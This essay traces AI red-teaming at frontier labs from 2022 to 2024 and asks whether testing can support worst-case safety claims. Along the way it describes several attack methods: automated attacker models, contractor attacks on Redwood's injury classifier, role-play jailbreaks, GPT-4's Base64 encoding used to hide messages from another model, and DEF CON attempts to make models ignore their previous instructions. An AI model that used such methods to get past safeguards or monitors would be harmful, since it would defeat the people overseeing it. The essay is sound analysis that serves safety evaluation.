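# Red-teaming at frontier AI labs since 2022 and whether it supports worst-case claims

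## What red-teaming is and what a worst-case claim requires

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. Armies and computer-security teams did it for decades before anyone tried it on artificial intelligence. Since 2022, it has become a routine part of pre-release testing at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs cite the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that regulators have begun to treat such results as their main evidence. How much the results can show depends on what the lab is claiming. Testing gives the least support to the claim that matters most for catastrophic misuse, which is that no input will make the system fail.

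Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and forbids it to recommend doses of prescription drugs. A tester hired for an afternoon asks for a dose, and the chatbot refuses. The tester keeps rewording the request, and the chatbot refuses thirty-eight more times before giving a dose in response to the fortieth message. The chain now knows that its chatbot can fail, but not how often customers will trigger the failure by accident, whether a worse failure exists, or how long a determined stranger would need to find one. If the chatbot had refused the fortieth message too, the tester's report would look better, but the chain would know even less.

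The chatbot's refusals are a safeguard, meaning anything intended to stop harmful use of a model. Labs train models to refuse, and many also run a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks what it scores as dangerous. The fortieth message is a jailbreak, a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one task or a few, while a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a harmful category, so its user does not have to start again with each new question. Labs describe their tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. OpenAI summarised the expert red-teaming of GPT-4 in a system card. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, acknowledged in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) that this exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

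### From war games to language models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had red teams that played the attacker against classified computer systems. Security people also used the term "tiger teams" for experts who test a system's defences by trying to break them. Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, used it in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), earlier than the 1990s date that Majumdar and colleagues give.

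Military red teams mainly questioned the assumptions behind a plan, often before anyone had acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have reduced red-teaming to searching for flaws in a finished model. The complaint is fair as history, but system cards report those searches, so we need to weigh the evidence they produce.

When a red team attacks a conventional computer, it either reads the protected file or does not, and the cause of a breach is usually an isolated mistake that a programmer can correct. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways in which AI systems differ as targets. They work in domains such as open-ended language, where conventional software never did well. They fail in ways that people do not predict, sometimes only in rare situations. Their inner workings are hard to read, so a tester who finds a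 failure often cannot explain it. Many of their well-known weaknesses also have no known fix, though according to the paper conventional computing has some unfixable flaws too, as exceptions.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, lists what a tester still does not know after finding a prompt that produces harmful text. The tester does not know why the prompt worked, which other prompts would work, or how likely the same prompt is to work again, since a model's output is partly random. People may also disagree about whether the text was harmful.

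### What counts as a failure

That last disagreement measurably affects published results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five included their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever automated judge they used.

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the judge matters. They had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 responses, which one attack had drawn from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Llama-3's rate was 1.9% under one judge and 7.7% under another. It looked safer than Llama-2 under the first judge and more dangerous under the second, although only the second difference remained statistically significant after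 correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found hardly any difference between the models.

Some of the disagreement between judges was plain error. The judge with the highest figure kept flagging refusals, mostly to help with bombs or other weapons. Other disagreements were real differences of opinion. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent and two passed it as parody. In these cases, the judges gave different weight to whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could hurt anyone.

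The study is small, and its human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. The eight judges agreed on most responses, unanimously scoring 918 as failed attacks and 10 as successful ones. But they split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successes.

### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule, and its result is an average. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model faces the same list. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, they measure only harms that somebody thought of when writing the questions. Red-teaming takes more human effort, but red-teamers can follow up a surprise, examine how a particular product will be used, and find kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Their findings often go into the next benchmark.

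The pharmacy's tester got one failure in forty messages, but a reported failure rate of 2.5% would mean very little because the tester was free to choose each message based on the previous answers. Kaur argues that an expert who works this way through a hundred probes has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require someone to start again from scratch. In practice the two methods overlap, since much published red-teaming runs an automated attack over a fixed list of prompts.

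An audit checks a system against a standard written beforehand and ends in a verdict. AI red-teaming has no such agreed standard. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises by AI developers and at a public event. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success, and official definitions of the practice also differ. They also repeat a warning from the older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. That seems right, because a team that expects a grade has a reason to steer testers away from the parts it worries about.

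### Four kinds of claim

Some notation helps distinguish the conclusions a lab might draw from a test. Let S be the set of inputs the claim covers, and let T be the set of inputs someone has tried. Let L(s) be the harm in the system's response to an input s, where s includes the random draw because the response depends partly on chance. Let c be the most harm anyone is willing to accept, so that a failure is any s with L(s) > c. Let W(S) and W(T) be the largest values of L(s) in S and T, respectively.

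| Claim | In notation | For the pharmacy's chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | L(s) > c for at least one s in S | Some message gets a dose out of it |
| Rate | If s follows a stated pattern of use, the probability that L(s) > c is at most p | Fewer than one customer message in 100,000 gets a dose |
| Worst-case | W(S) ≤ c | No message whatever gets a dose |
| Bounded-attacker | An attacker with stated skill, tools and time finds an s with L(s) > c with probability at most q | An amateur with a free weekend will probably not get a dose |

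Red-teaming is very good at showing that a system can fail, because one failure that others can reproduce is enough. Kaur observes that no number of clean results can rule out failures.

A rate claim needs more than a count of failures, because the rate depends on who prompts the model, what method they use, and how the answers are scored, as well as on the model itself. The claim also needs a link between the test and real use. Kaur shows that if the test prompts do not resemble what people will type after release, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures after release, because the system could behave perfectly on every kind of message in the test and badly on the kind that customers send.

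For a bounded-attacker claim, the testers have to be representative of the attackers. If one generalist finds no failures in an afternoon, that is little evidence about what a group of specialists could find in six months. The worst-case claim is the strongest of the four. If it holds, the failure rate within S is zero and no attacker who stays within S can succeed, however patient. But a low failure rate does not establish the worst-case claim. A chatbot might fail on only one message in a billion and still fail every time for someone who knows that message. Ordinary customers choose inputs more or less at random, while an attacker searches for one that causes a failure and can share it with others, so a low failure rate is less reassuring about deliberate misuse than about accidents.

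### Why testing cannot supply the upper bound

Every input that a tester tries belongs to S. The worst result among the tested inputs therefore cannot exceed the worst result overall:

W(T) ≤ W(S)

Suppose the pharmacy scores harm from 0 to 10, and the worst of the forty replies gets a 3. Then W(S) is at least 3, but it could be as high as 10. Another message could raise that minimum to 7, but more testing can't rule out a 10 unless it covers all of S. Short of that, testing gives only a lower bound on W(S). It can quickly refute the claim W(S) ≤ c by finding a reply that scores above c, but proving the claim requires an upper bound.

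The gap between a system's measured performance under attack and its worst case can be very large. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined five published defences for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, against attackers who may change each pixel slightly. Under the kind of attack used in the original evaluation, a classifier with one of the defences still named 75% of pictures correctly. A stronger search method brought that to zero. A second defence fell from 75% to below 10%. Only one of the five, which started at 47%, showed no comparable drop. The earlier attacks had missed these weaknesses. Results like these are why security researchers ask for an adaptive attack, one redesigned to suit the particular defence, before they believe a defence works.

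The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Four years later, Karger and Schell made the same argument about security after breaking into Multics, an operating system that the Air Force hoped to use for Secret and Top Secret files side by side. They wrote that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none.

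Testing every possible input is far less feasible for a language model than for the multiplier. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token messages. Testing them all at a billion messages a second would take more than a hundred billion billion times the age of the universe. Most of those messages are gibberish, but nobody can say in advance which ones are harmless, and real systems also accept inputs thousands of tokens long. Testers can improve coverage, the share of possible inputs, uses and failures that they have explored. In raw numbers that share stays close to zero, so any confidence about the remainder must rest on an argument that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

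Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Karger and Schell similarly wanted a security monitor that was tamper-proof, checked every access to data, and was small enough to prove correct. Large language models don't allow this kind of reasoning. Nobody wrote their rules line by line, and as Sinha and colleagues observe, people mostly understand them from their inputs and outputs. Mathematical guarantees exist in narrow settings. Uesato and colleagues describe certified training methods for classifiers under small changes to an input, and *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on a trained predictor's risk.

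For chatbots, existing theory counts against worst-case claims. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft cite theoretical and experimental work for the claim that if a model gives some output any probability above zero, a long enough prompt will elicit it. If S includes prompts of every length, a worst-case claim about the bare model is then false, not just unproven, unless the model gives every harmful output a probability of exactly zero. A lab can limit input length or put a classifier in front of the model, but then the claim is about the whole system, and somebody has to find an upper bound for that system. The Microsoft team therefore aims to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. That is a bounded-attacker claim, and in January 2025 the team judged that the cost of jailbreaking most models was still low.

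## Crowdworkers, attacking models and the experts hired for GPT-4, 2022 to early 2023

Until 2022, looking for a chatbot's failures mostly meant paying people to write test messages by hand. Microsoft had planned for many kinds of abuse of its chatbot Tay, but in 2016 users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company took Tay down and admitted to a "critical oversight". Between early 2022 and March 2023, DeepMind, Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried a different way to catch such oversights before release, though only the Redwood project aimed at anything like a worst-case claim.

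### A language model as the attacker

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, handed the job of writing test messages to a language model. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Later automated methods elaborate on their procedure, which is a loop of three steps:

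1. An attacking model, in this case Gopher again, writes a question.
2. The target chatbot answers it.
3. A classifier scores the answer for offensiveness. The team trained this one on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

Nobody has to read anything until the flagged answers come out, so the loop can run hundreds of thousands of times.

In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacking model the first line of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote half a million different questions, only about 2% of them offensive in themselves. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker whenever the classifier scored a reply as offensive. The most aggressive version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it had learned to exploit one weakness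 repeatedly, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Keeping the attacker closer to its original way of writing produced more varied questions but fewer offensive replies.

The chatbot's failure rate depends on the questions it is asked, so the 3.7% and 40% figures each apply to only one stream of questions. Perez and colleagues likewise wrote that if no test question had produced a harmful reply, this would be evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested.

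The loop was much better at supporting existence claims. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. The chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own and sent people to a suicide hotline in the wrong context. Of the replies to the original half million questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Some of these findings showed what to fix. The researchers traced one joke about dyslexic people to 546 copies in the training text, which a developer could delete before training the next model.

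They also compared the machine's questions with a set that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. Of the human attackers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any version of the machine. Each kind of attacker tried questions that the other neglected, so finding no failures with one of them would still have left known kinds of failure untested.

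Both models in the loop also limit what it can find. The attacking model writes more often about some subjects and groups than others, and a classifier trained to spot insults will not spot misinformation. If the classifier misses a type of failure, running the loop longer won't reveal it. Perez and colleagues therefore warned against treating the method as an exhaustive search. They also pointed out that an outside attacker needs only one success, while the developer has to defend against every possible attack. But the developer can run far more queries than a customer, inspect the training data and the model's internals, start before anyone else has access, and train the model on the failures it finds. Perez and colleagues suggested training attacker and target together, repeatedly finding failures and fixing them.

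### Adversarial training as a route to the worst case

This cycle of attack and repair is called adversarial training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued in 2018 that it could lead to good worst-case performance. He was concerned about future systems that could do irreversible damage quickly, for which good average performance is not enough. A developer can train an adversary to search for inputs that make such a system fail catastrophically, train the system on those inputs, and then repeat the search. The hope is that when the adversary stops finding such inputs, none remain.

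In the notation used earlier, adversarial training lowers W(T), the worst result found in testing, but it helps in the worst case only if W(S) falls too. Christiano himself raised the objection that some failures will probably escape the adversary however hard the developer tests. As an illustration, he supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The twentieth failure would then take about twelve days to find and the thirtieth about 34 years, and doubling the search time would turn up roughly one more failure. The world outside the lab is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it would expose many failures that the adversary had missed.

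Christiano had two responses. The first was to make the adversary's job easier, for instance by giving it tools for reading the model's internal computation or by letting it interfere with that computation directly. The second was to try to rule out only failures in which the system competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought that eliminating failures of competence, in which an unfamiliar situation confuses the system, was neither necessary nor possible in the worst case.

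Christiano also proposed the first serious test of the idea on language models, which Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, carried out. Daniel Ziegler, the project's lead author, explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divided the problem of aligning powerful AI into judging whether a system's individual actions are good and preventing rare catastrophic ones. Redwood wanted to study the second part separately, so it chose a task in which almost anyone could recognise a failure.

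### The injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that continued fan fiction. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One language model proposed the new sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored how likely it was to contain an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that contained an injury but was not discarded.

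After training a first version of the classifier on labelled story excerpts, the team went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

1. Contractors wrote their own examples, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score as safe. This added 1,492 examples to the training set.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
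3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, and sometimes partway through one, on all the data collected so far. To see whether it had become more robust, they measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

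| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training the classifier roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break it, with or without the tool. This is an early example of measuring a defence by the effort needed to break it, and it is evidence for a bounded-attacker claim about contractors like these. The evidence is not very reassuring, because a contractor with the tool could break the final classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than an unaided contractor had needed for the original.

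Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both missed so few largely because their threshold was very strict. They rejected anything with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including around a quarter of the harmless sentences. This did little harm in this task, because the system could write another sentence and human raters saw no significant drop in quality.

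Ziegler and colleagues had in mind systems that produce hundreds of millions of outputs. Even at a rate of two misses in about 100,000 excerpts, a hundred million excerpts would contain about 2,000 undetected injuries, though that figure is very rough because it rests on only two events. They acknowledged that random sampling could hardly distinguish their best and worst classifiers, which differed by a single miss.

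### Redwood's reassessment

The paper had already said that adversarial training "did not eliminate failures completely". In September 2022, four months after it appeared, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its original aim, a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as they could tell, and he regretted that their first announcement had been too positive.

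Some of the new evidence counted strongly against the classifier. After the paper came out, a member of the team used the rewriting tool to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to get through. The example took about 40 minutes to find. The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks in its training data. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which contained injuries.

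Ziegler also doubted the main positive result. He suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks and becoming more likely to flag text written that way. If so, the doubling of attack time is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who writes differently. The contractors' instructions were part of the problem, because they asked for the lowest possible score on text that still described an injury. Most contractors responded with borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had been hurt the day before, so the classifier was trained on few of the blatant injuries that mattered most.

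These results leave open whether adversarial training can work. Ziegler thought that poor choices in the training process could explain them. He suggested rewarding attackers for the most blatant failures, retraining far more often so that they could not keep reusing one trick, and choosing a different task. In the fan-fiction task, a classifier could fail because it did not understand a sentence. Christiano had already said that nobody could eliminate such failures of competence in the worst case, so the experiment hardly tested his hope of ruling out failures that take skill. It did show that a team aiming for worst-case reliability on a deliberately easy task, with months of paid attacks to train on, could still miss failures that one of its own members found in under an hour.

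Larger models may not eliminate mistakes of this sort. Ziegler and colleagues expected a bigger classifier to do substantially better, but they did not think it would change the basic situation. Safety researchers had often assumed that systems would naturally become robust to attack as they became more capable. The research organisation FAR.AI disputed this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It pointed out that even game-playing systems with superhuman ability had turned out to be highly vulnerable, so worst-case performance might continue to lag behind average performance.

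### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's first large exercise aimed to find, measure and reduce harmful outputs, a more modest goal than Redwood's. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In each attack, a worker talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The assistant offered two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the worse one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers reported success about 35% of the time.

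The assistant was really one of twelve models, and the workers did not know which. Anthropic built four types, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to show it how to act as an assistant;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model using rejection sampling, which generated 16 replies and offered the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
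- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used the scoring model's ratings as a reward.

The paper's best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. This holds on only one of the paper's two measures, the harmlessness score produced by the scoring model. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on that score, so some improvement was likely. The crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The finding may well be right, but it would be more convincing if it had come from a judge that played no part in the training.

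The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The 14 examples of good behaviour made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers because such examples had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests. They suggested that the fixed prompts used in those tests were less hostile than a person who can react to each reply. Even the best safeguards left a tail of very harmful conversations, which an average score conceals.

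### Disagreement and gaps in the Anthropic data

Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agreed on which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, half from the largest model with the 14 examples and half from the largest RLHF model, on the same scale the original attacker had used. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, it was 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55 at most. Ganguli and colleagues called this "poor to fair agreement". In 2026, Wan and colleagues documented a similar conflict between automated judges.

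The number of attacks also overstates how widely the exercise searched. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them, paid by the task, reused a template and changed only a word or two, much as Redwood's contractors reused tricks that had worked before. The researchers' main comparisons between models held up when they reanalysed the data to account for very prolific and very skilled workers. This makes the comparisons more reliable but doesn't widen the range of attacks tried.

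The recorded attempts also left out some kinds of attack. The researchers saw no attempt to get malicious code from the models, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff had got harmful output from the RLHF model by having it play a malevolent character, but the released dataset did not include this type of attack. A company that relied only on the 38,961 recorded attempts would have missed a type of failure that a few insiders already knew about.

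Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but neither they nor the researchers could necessarily tell whether the answer would work, so a confidently worded but useless recipe could count as a successful attack. This was another limitation of using crowdworkers, and it mattered more as models improved. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

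### Outside experts and GPT-4

OpenAI had used outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022, and in August it began recruiting experts to test GPT-4, its next large language model. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), which includes the model's system card, puts their number at more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, alignment research, economics, law, education and health care. The company chose these areas partly because earlier models had caused problems there and users were showing interest in them.

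The testing was qualitative. OpenAI guessed which areas carried the highest risk, had experts probe them, and adjusted its priorities based on what they found. It repeated the process as it added safeguards. The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and, later, versions with some of the safeguards in place.

The experts found many ways the model could cause harm before OpenAI added its safeguards, including helping people find websites selling illegal goods and helping plan attacks. When one expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with basic kitchen supplies, an early version supplied the steps. OpenAI used data from the experts to train the model to refuse such requests, and the version it released in March 2023 refused this one. The system card shows several such pairs, each with a harmful answer from the early model and a refusal from the final one. According to the card,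 OpenAI picked the examples to illustrate particular risks, and one example cannot show the range of ways a problem may appear. A refusal in one of these pairs shows only that OpenAI fixed the response to that request.

Some discoveries concerned what the model could do rather than whether it would refuse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could disguise a message so that another model could read it. Red-teaming is most useful when, as here, people with room to explore find an ability that leads to new tests, which the company can then run cheaply on later models.

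OpenAI also reported large average improvements. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But jailbreaks still worked, according to the same report, and OpenAI concluded that it needed to monitor for abuse after release and be ready to improve the model quickly.

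### What the GPT-4 exercise could not show

In the system card, OpenAI was fairly frank about the limits of the expert testing, beyond warning that it was not comprehensive. The company had picked people with research or industry experience in risks it already knew about. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees. OpenAI acknowledged that these backgrounds probably affected how the experts interpreted risks and which political and cultural questions they asked. It also said that its recruitment method favoured the concerns of academics and AI firms. Hiring another 50 people in the same way would not have closed these gaps in coverage.

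According to the system card, the experts also tested early versions of the model that preceded the one OpenAI released. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the public release. Retraining can remove failures the experts found, but it can also change behaviour they had found acceptable, so their results may not fully apply to the released model.

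Ahmad and colleagues see a trade-off in every choice of which version testers can access. A model without safeguards is useful for learning about dangerous abilities early, but it may be harder to use, and it does not behave like the product. A version with most safeguards behaves more like the product but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that apply to real users. Only the released system has all of its protections, and by then the public can use it too. They add that judging a model's answers takes more expertise as the model becomes more capable, so fewer people can do it.

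OpenAI was also uneasy about the term "red-teaming". Much of the work it called by that name was closer to stress testing, in which people look for unusual cases that cause harm without necessarily imitating an attacker. OpenAI said in a footnote to the system card that it was working towards clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances".

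## Public tests at DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI had hand-picked the experts who tested GPT-4. The Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, was open to almost anyone who queued. Contestants attacked chatbots from eight developers and found thousands of failures. But each developer's model got only a few hundred hours of testing, and the organisers had set up the event largely to broaden the range of people who do such tests.

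### How the 2023 contest worked

Three groups ran the contest: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists founded by Sven Cattell; SeedAI, Austin Carson's non-profit; and Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's non-profit, which led challenge design. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy backed the event, and the organisers based the challenges on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public.

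Cattell recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that developers lost interest in the contest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because people were already posting its failures online and the organisers seemed likely to do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel it. A successful trial with 30 students in March and support from the White House brought the developers back, on condition that the organisers hid which model was which and delayed disclosure for six months.

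Each contestant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the challenges' wording. Some challenges resembled ordinary hacking, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others required making a model produce bad arithmetic, false statements about law or politics, bias against a group of people, or instructions for spying on someone. Contestants submitted a conversation when they thought it had met the challenge, and a panel of judges awarded points for the submissions the organisers accepted.

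### What the contestants found

In Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers counted 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. The messages include the models' replies, so contestants wrote roughly 82,000 prompts. The organisers accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 conversations that contestants submitted. That is 42% of submissions and, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), 15.5% of all conversations.

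The organisers published a transparency report in April 2024. The table shows success rates from that report, as cited by ITPro Today, next to the number of conversations given in the slides.

| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
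| Grant administrator rights at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

ITPro Today concluded that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into error. The percentages support this less than they appear to, because they are shares of submissions, not attempts. Contestants submitted only what they believed had worked, so the figures partly measure how often the judges agreed with them. Bias is easier to dispute than an arithmetic error. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a model that said doctors had more value than other professions. Some judges took this as a remark about the profession's value to society,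 while Chowdhury thought the model was ranking people.

Results for particular tactics are better evidence, because the number of attempts is known. According to Axios, all 580 attempts to get a model to ignore its previous instructions failed, and 9.8% of 2,413 attempts that began by assigning the model a role succeeded. Contestants often did better by asking a question that contained a false assumption. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot explained that Qatar had large reserves of high-quality ore. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, and a user who mistakenly believed it was could have got the same answer.

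### How much testing each model received

If each of the 2,244 contestants used one 50-minute slot, they did 1,870 hours of testing in total, or about 230 per developer. Some may have returned for a second slot, but the contest had only 156 laptops and was open for 19 hours, according to the timetable in Pereira (2023), in *AI Village*. The total therefore could not have exceeded 2,964 hours, or about 370 per developer.

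If contestants had divided 230 hours evenly among the challenges, each model would have had about 11 hours of testing and 104 conversations per challenge. But they preferred some challenges to others, and the one on inconsistent treatment of groups drew only 191 conversations, about 24 per model. In 2022, Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers had produced more than twice as many conversations as all the DEF CON contestants. The crowdworkers averaged about 120 each, compared with fewer than eight at DEF CON, so the contest had a much wider range of testers, but each was far less persistent.

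Not all of those conversations were attacks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) drew on data from both DEF CON events and from a website where people shared ChatGPT conversations. The researchers read a sample from all three sources and found that most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do. At DEF CON, some of those questions may have been reasonable attempts at the misinformation challenges, which did not require a jailbreak.

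This was plenty of testing to support existence claims. The results also counted against some bounded-attacker claims, because no developer could say that an amateur with an hour to spare was unlikely to get false or biased output. A model that withstood its 11 hours of testing on one challenge would have been tested only against casual visitors with no time to prepare.

The contest could not support a useful rate claim about any one model. Unlike most customers, the contestants were trying to cause failures, and the published 15.5% figure pools results from eight very different systems. According to the transparency report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers provided research models with little safety training, while others provided systems with extra layers of protection.

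The contest hardly tested worst-case claims about catastrophic misuse. None of the 21 challenges involved seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon. Cattell writes that the organisers avoided common triggers for distress and wanted challenges suitable for teenagers, many of whom attend DEF CON. These rules were sensible for a public event, but they excluded some of the most dangerous material.

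### What the contest was for

In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote that the event was meant to increase the number of people who know how to evaluate language models, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the severity of what it found. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Black Tech Street, a group from Tulsa, Oklahoma, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the city's historic Greenwood district.

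Testers with different backgrounds found different flaws. CyberScoop reports that Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural non-profit in Tulsa, asked about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from MIT, found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German, his native language, than in English. A team with no Oklahomans or German speakers could easily have missed both flaws. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said that a company could not do such testing at scale on its own.

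The organisers also wanted data for policymakers, who had taken a strong interest in red-teaming that summer as the White House secured testing commitments from leading labs. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, likewise describes public exercises as valuable because they teach people how these systems fail and put communities' concerns first.

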